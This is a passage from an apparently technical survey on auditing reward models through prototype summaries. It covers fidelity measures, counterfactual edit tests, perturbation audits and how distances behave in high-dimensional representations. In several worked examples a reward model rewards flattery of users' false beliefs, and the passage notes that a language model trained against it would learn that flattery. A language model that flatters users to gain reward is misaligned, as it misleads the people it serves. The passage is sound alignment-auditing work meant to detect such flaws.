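| PAL, two prototypes | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, same for everyone | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

PAL did 5 to 12 points worse than an ordinary model that ignores individual differences, but the comparison was uneven. The ordinary model trained on the unfiltered data, which included many people with too few judgements for PAL to use, and its training also adjusted the underlying language model. PAL's language model stayed frozen, and for Arena the filtered training set contained only 23 people. The result gives no support for the idea that two types of person capture real disagreements about chatbot replies, though it doesn't show that prototypes are harmful.

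Ryan and colleagues instead describe each person in a paragraph of text, which they argue is far more interpretable than PAL's arrays of numbers. The text is certainly easier to read, but it can still be mostly generic. GPT-4o-mini checked the descriptions from their largest model against what people had said they wanted from a chatbot and judged 56% to be strong matches, but it also accepted 46% to 47% of descriptions paired with a random person. Prototypes with clear text could be generic in the same way.

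### Good and bad responses overlap

The shortest possible prototype summary has one good example and one bad one. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) give a reason to expect little from such a summary. They fed preferred and rejected responses to Llama, Gemma and Qwen language models and compared the models' internal representations. The two groups had clearly different averages but mostly overlapped.

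They also trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the entries in a representation, to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. Its accuracy on held-out data ranged from 58% to 80%, depending mainly on the dataset. Accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower when judging one response alone than when choosing between two. The models studied were language models rather than reward models, and the labels were the preferences recorded in the datasets. Noisy labels partly explain the low accuracy, since the people who labelled one of the datasets agreed only about 63% of the time.

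The reported gap between the averages, 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations, is less impressive than it looks because tiny differences add up over many dimensions. In one dimension, a gap of 3 would let a simple cut-off classify 93% of responses correctly. With 800 responses in each group and 4,096 dimensions, however, chance alone would put the averages about 3.2 standard deviations apart, measured in units of a single dimension's spread. The separation does seem to be real, because a test against shuffled labels detected it in eight of nine settings, but the probe's accuracy is a better guide to its size.

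Because of the overlap, many preferred responses look just like rejected ones, so the average preferred response is a poor example to use in a summary, even if the summary predicts choices well. As shown earlier, two prototypes can reproduce any linear reward head exactly, but they generally won't if they are placed at the two averages. A reader who saw typical responses from each side might not be able to tell which side was preferred.

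Differences between prompts may cause much of the overlap between preferred and rejected responses. Suppose that, along the direction that best separates the two groups, responses vary by 20 points depending on topic, but each preferred response is 1 point ahead of the rejected response to the same prompt. The groups would overlap almost completely, yet every pair would be ranked correctly. An analyst could remove the differences between prompts by subtracting the average representation of all responses to a prompt before choosing prototypes. The prototypes would then represent ways of being better or worse than other responses to the same prompt, so the auditor would need to see those responses too.

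Even a clear separation can be misleading. The separation was strongest on Nectar, where Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probe's errors involved preferred and rejected responses of different lengths. They attribute this to the dataset and suggest training on responses of similar length. Otherwise, a "good" prototype from such data might represent little more than a typical length.

### The guarantee and its limits

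In a design like Proto-RM, a response can affect the score only through its similarity to the prototypes. A developer can therefore calculate exactly how changing a prototype's value will affect a score. If a prototype turned out to represent flattery, reducing its value by 1 would take 0.6 points off the score of a response with a 60% share in that prototype. With a summary fitted after the reward model is trained, the same calculation is only a prediction about the reward model.

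But the guarantee does not explain why the network places a response near the flattery prototype. The layers that compute the representation are as opaque as in any other reward model, and responses they place close together may not seem similar to a person. If the prototypes were real responses, an auditor could read them, but would still have to guess what the other responses near them have in common.

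Giving an existing reward model this guarantee requires retraining, which produces a different reward model. Proto-RM is accurate enough to make such a replacement worth trying on current models. Auditing the replacement would be useful only if the developer then used it to train the language model, because the original might reward something else.

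## Testing whether the summary is faithful

Before an auditor relies on a fitted summary, an analyst has to measure how well it imitates the reward model. Researchers developed most of the tests below for other kinds of explanation.

### Measuring agreement

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) defines fidelity as the share of examples on which an explanation gives the same answer as the model it explains. For a reward model, each example is a pair of responses to a prompt not used in the fitting, and the summary agrees with the model if both score the same response higher. With 1,000 independent pairs, an agreement of 90% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so 1,000 pairs from 40 prompts give a much less certain estimate.

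The agreement rate also depends on the margin between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Suppose a summary agrees with the reward model on 97% of pairs with a margin above 2 points and on 60% of pairs with a margin below half a point. If nine tenths of the test pairs have wide margins and the rest have narrow ones, overall agreement is 93%. If the split is even, it is 79%. An analyst should therefore report agreement separately for narrow, medium and wide margins.

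Correlation between scores uses more of the information, but it can mislead badly if the analyst pools different prompts:

| | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | Tax answer 1 | Tax answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Summary | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation across the four responses is 0.8, yet the summary gets both preferences backwards. It captures only that poems score higher than tax answers, a difference that has no effect on training. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores before calculating the correlation removes this difference, and the correlation drops to −1.

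*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in a test of whether open language models can stand in for closed ones. The test compared how strongly Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o leaned towards "true" or "false" on a set of yes-or-no questions. Across all the questions, r² was 0.66, meaning that a straight-line fit to one model's leanings accounted for 66% of the variation in the other's. When the questions were split by correct answer, r² was only 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other, so much of the apparent match came from both models getting the answer right.

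Correlation also ignores scale. If all of a summary's score differences are half the correct size, the correlation is still perfect, but the summary predicts a 73% preference where the reward model predicts 88%. The average absolute error in score differences is therefore worth reporting too.

These figures hold only for responses like those in the test. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes explanations that match a model on a finite sample from those constrained to equal it on every input. A prototype summary is the first kind. Ozaki and colleagues calculate how many examples would guarantee a given fidelity for a decision tree, but they assume that one of the candidate trees can reproduce the model exactly. Ten prototypes probably could not do that for a network with billions of parameters.

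### Why accuracy is the wrong target

Fidelity compares the summary with the reward model, and accuracy compares it with human choices. Suppose a reward model matches human choices on 70 of 100 pairs, and on the other 30 it prefers a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A summary built mainly around correctness might do as follows:

| | Pairs | Summary matches people | Summary matches reward model |
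|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model matches people | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| Reward model prefers short wrong answer | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 60 |

The summary is 80% accurate, which is better than the reward model, but its fidelity is only 60%. It is nearly useless to an auditor because it does not reproduce 25 of the 30 mistakes the audit is meant to find. Tuning the summary on human labels would make this problem worse.

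High fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear models to the outputs of neural networks trained to predict numbers. In several cases the linear model copied the network closely but predicted the true values less accurately than the network did, and sometimes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. The copy missed the small part of the network's behaviour that made the network better. A summary of a reward model could just as easily miss the behaviour that makes the reward model worse.

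### Rare failures behind a high average

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured whether explanations are equally faithful for different groups of people. They trained classifiers on four tables of data, on income, bar examination results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and then fitted four common kinds of explanation. Their main measure is

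gap = largest value, over all groups, of (overall fidelity − fidelity within the group)

For LIME, which fits a simple model around each individual prediction, the fidelity gap reached 21.4 percentage points on the bar examination data with five racial groups, even though overall fidelity was above 85%. For explanations that describe the whole classifier, as a prototype summary does, the largest gap was 13.5 points. Many other gaps were below 1 point. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, and giving every group equal weight when fitting decision trees usually helped little. LIME's gaps grew when it used fewer features, which is discouraging for a summary meant to be short.

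Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the gap between a model's average outputs for two groups by exactly the difference between the explanation's average signed errors on each group. These are older results on small tables, but the same arithmetic applies to reward models. Suppose a reward model scores job recommendations for women 0.3 points lower than matching ones for men. If the summary's scores are on average 0.4 points too high for women and 0.1 too high for men, the penalty disappears from the summary. An analyst should therefore check the direction of the errors in each group as well as their number.

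A bias can also be confined to a few prompts. Suppose that in 200 of 10,000 test prompts the user states a false belief, and that the reward model then always prefers the response that agrees with it. The summary always predicts the opposite:

| Prompts | Number | Summary agrees with reward model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states a false belief | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,500 | 96.9% |
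| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

The summary is wrong on all 200 prompts where the bias operates, even though its overall fidelity is 95%. Correcting its 300 other errors would raise fidelity to 98%, but the summary would mislead the auditor just as badly. A language model trained against this reward model would be rewarded for flattery on all 200 prompts.

The auditor can find the bias by reading the 500 pairs on which the summary and the reward model disagree. Of these pairs, 40% involve a false belief, so a random sample of ten would include at least one such case 99% of the time. A random sample of ten from the whole test set would include at least one only 18% of the time. The auditor doesn't need to suspect flattery in advance, whereas measuring fidelity by group requires defining the right group.

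### Changing one behaviour at a time

A summary can also predict the right choice for the wrong reason. Chlenski and colleagues tested for this by deleting one sentence at a time from each question and its accompanying text, and measuring how much each model's answer changed. For the typical pair of models, r² was 0.72 for the answers but 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. Models that agreed on the answer often relied on different parts of the text. The gap narrowed when the researchers accounted for the correct answers, and reversed on questions that both models got right.

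The equivalent for a reward model is a counterfactual test, which changes one property of a response and checks whether the score moves as the explanation predicts. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to plain-language explanations. Its system takes a pair of scored responses and generates short descriptions, called mechanisms, of what the higher-scored response does better, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

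A language model then makes two edits to test each mechanism. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower the score. Testing both directions partly guards against edits that raise or lower every score for unrelated reasons.

He and colleagues first trained their explainer to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. They then generated several mechanisms per pair, ran both edits, and trained the explainer to prefer mechanisms that passed to those that failed. They compared the explainer with contrastive explanations, which Junqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. That method rewrites responses along a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity or correctness, to see which rewrites change the reward model's preference.

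The table shows the results for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, with three mechanisms for each of 300 new pairs.

| Source of mechanisms | Preference prediction | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 74.47% | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |
| GPT-4o | 74.56% | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| RewardExplainer, imitation only | 73.56% | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
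| RewardExplainer, after feedback | 91.56% | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

The trained explainer did best on every measure, but its preference prediction score was almost twice its success rate on the two edits. On two other reward models, trained explainers of various sizes passed both edits for 38% to 45% of mechanisms.

The gap arises largely because preference prediction never tests whether the mechanism affects the reward model's score. A second language model reads the mechanism and both responses, and picks the response that shows more of the described behaviour. The mechanism passes if that response has the higher score. Suppose a reward model rewards only correctness, and in one pair the correct response happens to use bullet points. The mechanism "uses bullet points" would pass on that pair, although adding bullet points to the other response would not raise its score.

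An edit with no systematic effect should raise the score about half the time, so the 27% success rate for contrastive explanations is strangely low. Before editing, a language model checks whether the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the other. The published percentages correspond to counts out of all 900 mechanisms, which suggests that failures of this check were counted as failed edits. If so, the trained explainer's lead comes partly from describing real differences between responses, not only from knowing which differences affect the score.

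An edit also counts as a success however small the change in score, but a prototype summary predicts amounts, so it should face a stricter test. In the worked example with three features, the summary predicts that raising the curt error's agreement from 0.3 to 0.9 will add 0.82 points, and that raising its length from 0.2 to 0.8 will add 0.45. If the reward model's score rises by 0.1 for agreement and 0.9 for length, the summary has both directions right but is wrong about which behaviour matters more. The analyst should therefore compare the predicted and actual changes over many edits, and report both the share with the correct direction and the average error. An r² alone could mislead, because it is the same whether the predictions are right or have every sign reversed.

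He and colleagues also give some evidence that their mechanisms are useful. They added the suspicious ones, such as padding and polished language, to rejected responses and trained each reward model further on the edited data. FsfairX's accuracy on a benchmark of reward-model exploits rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The gain over ordinary data was smaller for the other two reward models, and only 0.4 points for one.

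### Edits that change too much

Counterfactual tests assume that the edit changes only the intended behaviour, which is hard to achieve. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "Why are waves always on land?" and the mechanism is that the response invites the user to specify the type of wave. The lower-scored response ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. Replacing it with a question about which type of wave the user meant raised the score by 2.5 points, but this edit removed an irrelevance as well as adding the invitation. Deleting the one sentence containing the invitation from the higher-scored response lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Both edits count as successes, but most of the 2.5-point rise may not be due to the invitation.

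Two language models rated the quality of such edits above 9 out of 10 on average, over 50 pairs of responses. One of these models had also made the edits, so the ratings are weak evidence that side effects are rare. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses similar edits to train reward models, calls perfect counterfactuals for text intractable and treats rewrites by language models as approximations.

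*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) partly solves this problem by rewriting every response twice. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a positive tone and deducts 0.5 points for typing errors, and the original response is negative and contains errors.

| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | −0.5 |
| Rewrite | Positive | Corrected | 1.0 |
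| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | Corrected | 0.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1.5 points for tone, because the rewrite also corrected errors. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 1 point. Reber and colleagues confirmed that such side effects are a real problem. They rewrote chatbot responses twice, first to reverse their tone and then to restore it, and the scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, did not return to their original distribution.

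The method provably gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their influence on the score must add to that of the behaviour under test. Rewrites that change sycophancy could easily violate both. A language model may introduce a factual error when told to make a response agree with a mistaken user, and may correct an error when told to make the response disagree. The effect of agreement on the score may also depend on whether the answer is correct.

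One advantage of a prototype summary is that an analyst can measure the edited text's features again and compute the summary's prediction from them, instead of assuming that only one feature changed. If an edit meant to add agreement also makes the response longer, the prediction includes the effect of length. This accounts for side effects that the features record, but not for others, such as the irrelevant question about the moon.

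### Perturbing prompts and responses

Another kind of test uses edits that should not affect the preference. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied ten such edits to 26 reward models. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter both responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding headings and lists, translating it, or both translating and restructuring it.

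For each preference pair, the researchers recorded how much the reward model's probability for the response people preferred dropped. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To check whether chance could explain the result, they randomly reversed the signs of the drops many times and counted how often this gave a result as large as the real one. They also corrected for running many tests, since ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

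By their count, 21 of the 26 models failed to remain reliable on chat prompts. Changes to the responses reduced reliability more than changes to the prompts did. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the effect size was 0.23 for typing errors in the prompt, but 0.44 for both synonyms and translation in the responses. Lengthening the responses had no significant effect on this model. The translation result is hard to interpret, because a reward model may reasonably have a weaker preference between two answers when neither is in the user's language.

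Zang and colleagues also trained language models against ten of the reward models, with and without perturbations. Perturbed training harmed the language models more when the reward model had a larger effect size, with a rank correlation of −0.881. They had chosen five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which makes a strong correlation more likely than in a random selection.

A faithful summary should reproduce the reward model's weaknesses. The Skywork model loses a good deal of confidence when words are replaced with synonyms, but a summary based on correctness, length and agreement would predict no loss, because synonyms leave those features almost unchanged. Applying the same perturbations to the summary and the reward model would reveal this mismatch. If only the reward model's confidence drops, the summary makes the model look more robust than it is.

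### Tests inside the network

An analyst with access to the weights can also change the representation directly, without rewriting any text. The mismatch Nadaf found between components' contributions and the effects of swapping them came from such a test. It used only three preference pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, while the rest of the study used 695 pairs. For the helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last three layers made the largest contributions (up to 5.60 points), but swapping components in the first two layers had the largest effects (up to 30.31 points). Swapping an early component changes the input to every later layer, so a large effect there is not surprising.

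Nadaf also estimated the directions in the representation that correspond to six concepts, and added each direction to the Skywork model's internal state. Adding "agreement" raised the score almost linearly, by about 1 point per unit. This does not clearly confirm that the model rewards agreement, because adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit and adding "hedging", which is more or less the opposite, raised it by 0.71. The directions probably share something that their names do not describe. The same model also scored the sycophantic version lower in two test pairs with actual text.

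Two pairs are far too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason to trust edited text over edited representations. An internal test of a prototype summary should include controls, such as directions for opposite concepts and random directions of the same length. If these controls all raise the score, the test has not confirmed the summary.

### A test plan for a prototype summary

An analyst could start by fitting the summary 20 times, each time on a random half of the fitting prompts, and comparing the results. The summaries should predict the same effects, but their prototypes need not match, because many responses are nearly interchangeable and different weights can give the same scores. If flattery raises the score in 12 of the 20 summaries and lowers it in 8, the auditor should disregard what they claim about flattery, even if all 20 have a fidelity of 90%. Explanations can also differ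 when average results are stable. When He and colleagues trained one explainer three times, both edits succeeded for between 42.9% and 44.5% of mechanisms, which does not show that the three versions gave the same explanations.

The summary then has to beat simpler alternatives on the same held-out pairs. These should include the random prototypes and the plain weighted list already described, as well as a rule that uses only length and learns from the fitting prompts whether to prefer longer or shorter responses. This rule shows how much of the agreement comes from length. The analyst should repeat the comparison on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in length, so the rule has little information to use.

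To judge whether a lead is real, the analyst can resample whole prompts many times and count how often it disappears. Any claim an auditor would act on should also pass counterfactual tests in both directions, including rewrites of rewrites to check for side effects. Separate tests with people are needed to find out whether the summary helps them.

The analyst should report the summary's agreement with the reward model separately for the top few responses to each prompt, because training pushes a language model towards the highest-scoring responses. Agreement across all pairs barely reflects errors among these responses. With 64 responses to a prompt there are 2,016 possible pairs, and only 6 of them compare two of the top four. A summary could get all 6 wrong and still agree with the reward model on 99.7% of pairs.

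Another useful measure is how much reward an auditor would lose by picking the response the summary ranks highest. Suppose the 64 responses average 2.0 points under the reward model, the best scores 5.0, and the summary's top-ranked response scores 4.1. That response achieves 70% of the possible gain over the average. Comparing it with the best response may reveal what the summary omits.

Some of these responses will be far from every prototype, where the summary predicts little or no preference. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises reporting how many test cases an explanation covers acceptably and flagging the regions where it is unreliable. For a prototype summary, the analyst could set a minimum total similarity to the prototypes and mark any response below it as "no prediction". If a summary agrees with the reward model on 90% of ordinary pairs but does no better than chance among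 the top responses, it can still describe how the model treats typical text. However, the auditor should not use it to predict what a language model will learn from the reward.

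## Where similarity fails in high-dimensional representations

A summary that reproduces a reward model's choices can still mislead readers if the responses it counts as similar share nothing a person would recognise. This risk is small when the representation has three named features, but serious when it has 4,096 unlabelled numbers, as the Skywork model's does. The measurements below come from language models, text encoders (networks that turn texts into vectors for comparison) and image encoders. Nobody seems to have published the same measurements for a reward model.

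### Distances that are nearly all equal

If the coordinates of two points in d dimensions are independent draws from the same normal distribution, their squared distance is a sum of d independent terms. The mean of that sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(2/d), which is 82% for three coordinates, 45% for ten and 2.2% for 4,096. With 4,096 such coordinates, almost all pairs of points are about the same distance apart, an effect called distance concentration.

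Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, simulated 500 points from each of seven distributions, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. After rescaling every coordinate to the same mean and spread, the distances concentrated at the same rate for all seven. As the dimension rose, small random changes to a point more often changed which point was its nearest neighbour. If a reward model's representations behaved like this, fixing a typo could change which prototype an auditor sees as the closest match.

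Concentration also weakens the scoring formula. If an analyst sets the feature weights so that a typical squared distance is 1, a spread of 2.2% puts nearly all similarities between 0.35 and 0.38. Each prototype then adds almost the same amount to every response's score, and these amounts mostly cancel when subtracting one response's score from another's. Weights 45 times as large would raise the standard deviation of the squared distance to about 1, but a typical similarity would then be around 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and the prototype values would have to be enormous to compensate. Proto-RM's formula avoids these tiny numbers because it divides by the total similarity, which leaves only the differences between distances.

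Real representations are less extreme, since their entries are correlated and some vary much more than others. The participation ratio allows for both:

effective dimensions = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction of the data. It equals d if every direction has the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For bell-shaped data, replacing d by this number in √(2/d) gives the correct spread. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured it for nineteen encoders, nine of them plain language models with no training for comparing texts. The last column below follows from those measurements.

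| Encoder | Numbers per text | Effective dimensions | Relative spread of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | about 2 | about 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 16 | 35% |
| BERT-base | 768 | 50 | 20% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 4,096 | 115 | 13% |
| all-mpnet-base | 768 | 170 | 11% |
| Equal, independent coordinates | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2.2% |

The first three are plain language models, and the next two had extra training for comparing texts. Mistral-7B's representation has as many dimensions as the Skywork model's, but its distances vary by 35%, so the bell-curve calculation greatly overstates the problem for models like Mistral-7B.

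Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found that distances were mildly concentrated in five language models. They compared final-layer representations of 50,000 text fragments of about 20 words each. For one model, Pythia, every distance between fragments of books was above 15 and only two were below 20, though the distances varied more than in simulated data. The simplest fix is to compute similarity on a short list of features, since even ten equal and independent features give a spread of 45%.

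### Responses that are close to everything

A hub is a point that appears among the nearest neighbours of far more points than average. Hubs arise because, in many dimensions, the squared distance between two independent points is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre of the data. A point slightly closer to the centre is therefore slightly closer to all the other points.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, trace hubs to uneven density rather than to dimension alone. When they spread 20,000 points evenly over a sphere in 32 dimensions, so that no point was more central than another, no hubs appeared. Points drawn from a normal distribution in 32 dimensions did produce hubs, and removing the most central points would only turn the next most central into hubs.

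Nielsen and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbours of each fragment and called a fragment a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists. The average is ten. These are the results for fragments from a varied collection of web pages, papers and code:

| Language model | Hubs among 50,000 fragments | Lists containing the largest hub |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 220 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 279 |
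| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 700 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 2,723 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 887 |

One of Pythia's largest hubs was part of a citation list about packing boxes into bins. The hubs mostly appeared beside texts with unrelated meanings. Llama-3-8B, the closest relative of the Skywork model here, had fairly mild hubs, but training a reward model may change that. Pythia had no hubs after 512 training steps and 484 after 64,000.

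Hubs matter most when an analyst selects prototypes. SPOT and k-medoids favour examples close to many responses, so they are likely to select hubs, even if a reader sees no connection between a hub and the responses it represents. Hubs have less effect on the scores, because a prototype that is about equally similar to every response adds about the same amount to each score.

The opposite problem is a point that is not among the nearest neighbours of any other point. Salvy and colleagues found that 9% to 31% of the items in their collections of images and music appeared in no list of five nearest neighbours. The 1% of items that appeared most often did so 4.4 to 16.6 times as often as average. If a rare kind of flattering reply were missing from every such list, an auditor who browsed from each response to its nearest neighbours would never reach it.

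The repair that worked best in their comparison multiplies the distance between points i and j by

μ̄ / √(μᵢ μⱼ)

where μᵢ is the average distance from point i to its nearest neighbours and μ̄ is the average of these values over all points. Suppose a response is 10 units from a hub and 11 from a better match, and the average neighbour distance is 8 for the hub and 12 for the match. Dividing by the square roots gives 3.54 and 3.18, so the better match is now closer. Repeating the correction until every point has the same average neighbour distance almost eliminated hubs. Across the datasets, the most frequent 1% went from 8.8 times the average to 1.7 times, and the share of points that were nobody's neighbour fell from 20% to about zero.

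The corrected distance depends on which other responses are in the pool, so the feature weights no longer fully explain why two responses count as similar. This is a drawback for a summary, so it seems better to use the correction when selecting prototypes but not when computing the score.

### A few coordinates that outweigh the rest

Many tools compare texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

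cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

One large coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, −1, 0) have second coordinates of opposite sign, yet their cosine similarity is 0.9998.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found individual coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in four language models. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between random words. In the same layer of BERT, similarities computed without one coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities.

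These coordinates had much less influence on the models' behaviour. Setting the dominant ones to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed next-word predictions. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, so a similarity based on them might match two responses because of their punctuation.

Parupudi's broader and more recent study compared nineteen ways of measuring similarity on seven datasets of human judgements about how sentences relate in meaning. Nine of the encoders tested were "crowded", meaning that a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. On these, the best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation with human judgements by 0.055 on average, from a low base of 0.324. On the other ten encoders, the gain was only 0.001.

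Squared distance is no more reliable than cosine, because a coordinate with a large variance still dominates it. A coordinate that is large but constant causes no problem, since it cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. On the crowded encoders in the study, the exponential of squared distance, the same kind of similarity as in the scoring formula, did 0.006 worse than cosine. Comparing the rank order of the coordinates did 0.053 better, since a huge coordinate then counts only as the highest rank.

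Deleting the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's correlation on the crowded encoders from 0.324 to 0.417 and removed 87% of the alternatives' advantage. Deleting ten random directions removed only 10% of it. But on the well-spread encoders, deleting the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information. In a reward model, the reward head might rely on one of them.

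Timkey and van Schijndel preferred to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought similarities closer to human judgements in almost every layer. For squared distance, standardising is equivalent to giving each coordinate a feature weight of 1 divided by its variance.

The drawback of equalising the variances is that it raises the number of effective dimensions. Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, would raise a 4,096-number representation to 4,096 effective dimensions and bring back the 2.2% spread. Lopez Fune describes a similar trade-off for cosine, where removing the bias towards a common direction exposes the underlying concentration.

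### Similarity that depends on arbitrary units

Even without a dominant coordinate, the scale of each coordinate may be partly an accident of training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a simple type of recommender system, which predicts what a user will like from the product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. One scaling that preserves the predictions gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

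In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items from five known groups, three permitted scalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items. The proof covers only linear models trained with one common penalty. A second penalty fixes the scale, but not necessarily at a value that makes the similarities meaningful.

Rescaling the representations a reward head uses can change their similarities without changing the scores. Suppose the head adds two entries with weights of 1, and a prototype sits at (2, 2). Response a, at (2, 0), and response b, at (0, 2), both score 2 and have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the prototype. If we triple the first entry of every representation, including the prototype, and cut that entry's weight to one third, all the scores stay the same. But the cosine similarity rises to 0.95 for a and falls to 0.32 for b. Their squared distances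 from the prototype, which were both 4, become 4 for a and 36 for b.

This rescaling is possible in practice because Llama-based models multiply each entry by a learned number just before the final linear layer. Moving a factor from those numbers into the final layer's weights would leave every score unchanged. Standardising removes this particular ambiguity, because dividing an entry by its standard deviation cancels any factor applied to it. Steck and colleagues also suggest training a model on cosine similarity from the start, but that doesn't help with a reward model that is already trained.

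### Close in meaning, far apart in reward

Suppose an analyst has made all these repairs, so that every coordinate has the same variance and none is correlated with another. Overall similarity may still say almost nothing about reward. Assume for simplicity that the reward depends on only one coordinate. (Any linear head fits this description once the axes are rotated so that one of them points along the head, and rotation leaves distances unchanged.)

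If δⱼ is the difference between two responses on coordinate j, their squared distance is the sum of all d terms δⱼ², and their squared score difference is proportional to δ₁² alone. For bell-shaped data, the correlation between the two is

Var(δ₁²) / √(Var(δ₁²) × d Var(δ₁²)) = 1/√d

That is 0.58 for three coordinates and about 0.016 for 4,096.

Looking only at the closest neighbours helps little. In 4,096 dimensions, a squared distance four standard deviations below average is only 9% smaller than average, and about one pair in 30,000 is that close. Each coordinate contributes equally to the distance on average, so the expected squared score difference is also only 9% smaller. A linear head would have to give almost identical scores to two almost identical responses, but hardly any pairs are that similar.

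Unequal variances can strengthen or weaken the correlation. If the reward head points along a principal direction that holds a share s of the total variance, the correlation is s times the square root of the number of effective dimensions. With Mistral-7B's 16 effective dimensions, the correlation is 0.4 when that direction holds 10% of the variance and 0.004 when it holds 0.1%. A small number of effective dimensions therefore helps only if the reward depends on one of the high-variance directions.

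*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) addresses texts that are similar in topic but differ in appeal. Two replies to a tax question might differ only in the sentence about whether the expense is deductible. A representation dominated by topic and wording would place them close together, although one is right and the other wrong. This fits Galatolo and Beloucif's finding that preferred and rejected responses mostly overlap.

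### Close in reward, far apart in meaning

The obvious remedy is to give the rewarded direction more weight. Suppose the reward coordinate has a weight of g and each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a weight of 1, and define the difference in content as the squared distance over those 4,095 coordinates. The weighted distance then correlates with the difference in reward and the difference in content as follows.

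| Weight g on the reward coordinate | Correlation with squared score difference | Correlation with difference in content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

In this idealised case the squares of the two correlations add up to 1, so increasing one reduces the other. At the bottom of the table, a prototype's neighbours have almost the same score as the prototype but are otherwise a random selection of responses. In this limit, a recipe and a limerick could serve as exact prototypes. The summary is then accurate, but a person can't tell from the prototype what the other responses are like.

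One way to ignore irrelevant differences between responses is to measure distance only along the reward head. If the head rewarded only flattery, the neighbours of a flattering reply would all be flattering, whatever their topics, and an auditor would soon notice. But a reward head usually adds up several features, so responses can earn the same reward for different reasons. The head from the earlier example gives 2 points per unit of correctness and 1.2 per unit of agreement. If two responses are equally long, an honest one with correctness 0.8 and agreement 0.1 earns 1.72 points from those two features, and so does a flattering one with correctness 0.32 and agreement 0.9. The distance between them along the reward head is zero, which hides the difference an auditor is looking for.

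With named features there is a way to soften the trade-off. Instead of measuring distance along the total score, the analyst can weight each feature by the square of its own effect on the score:

d(x, p) = Σⱼ cⱼ² (xⱼ − pⱼ)²

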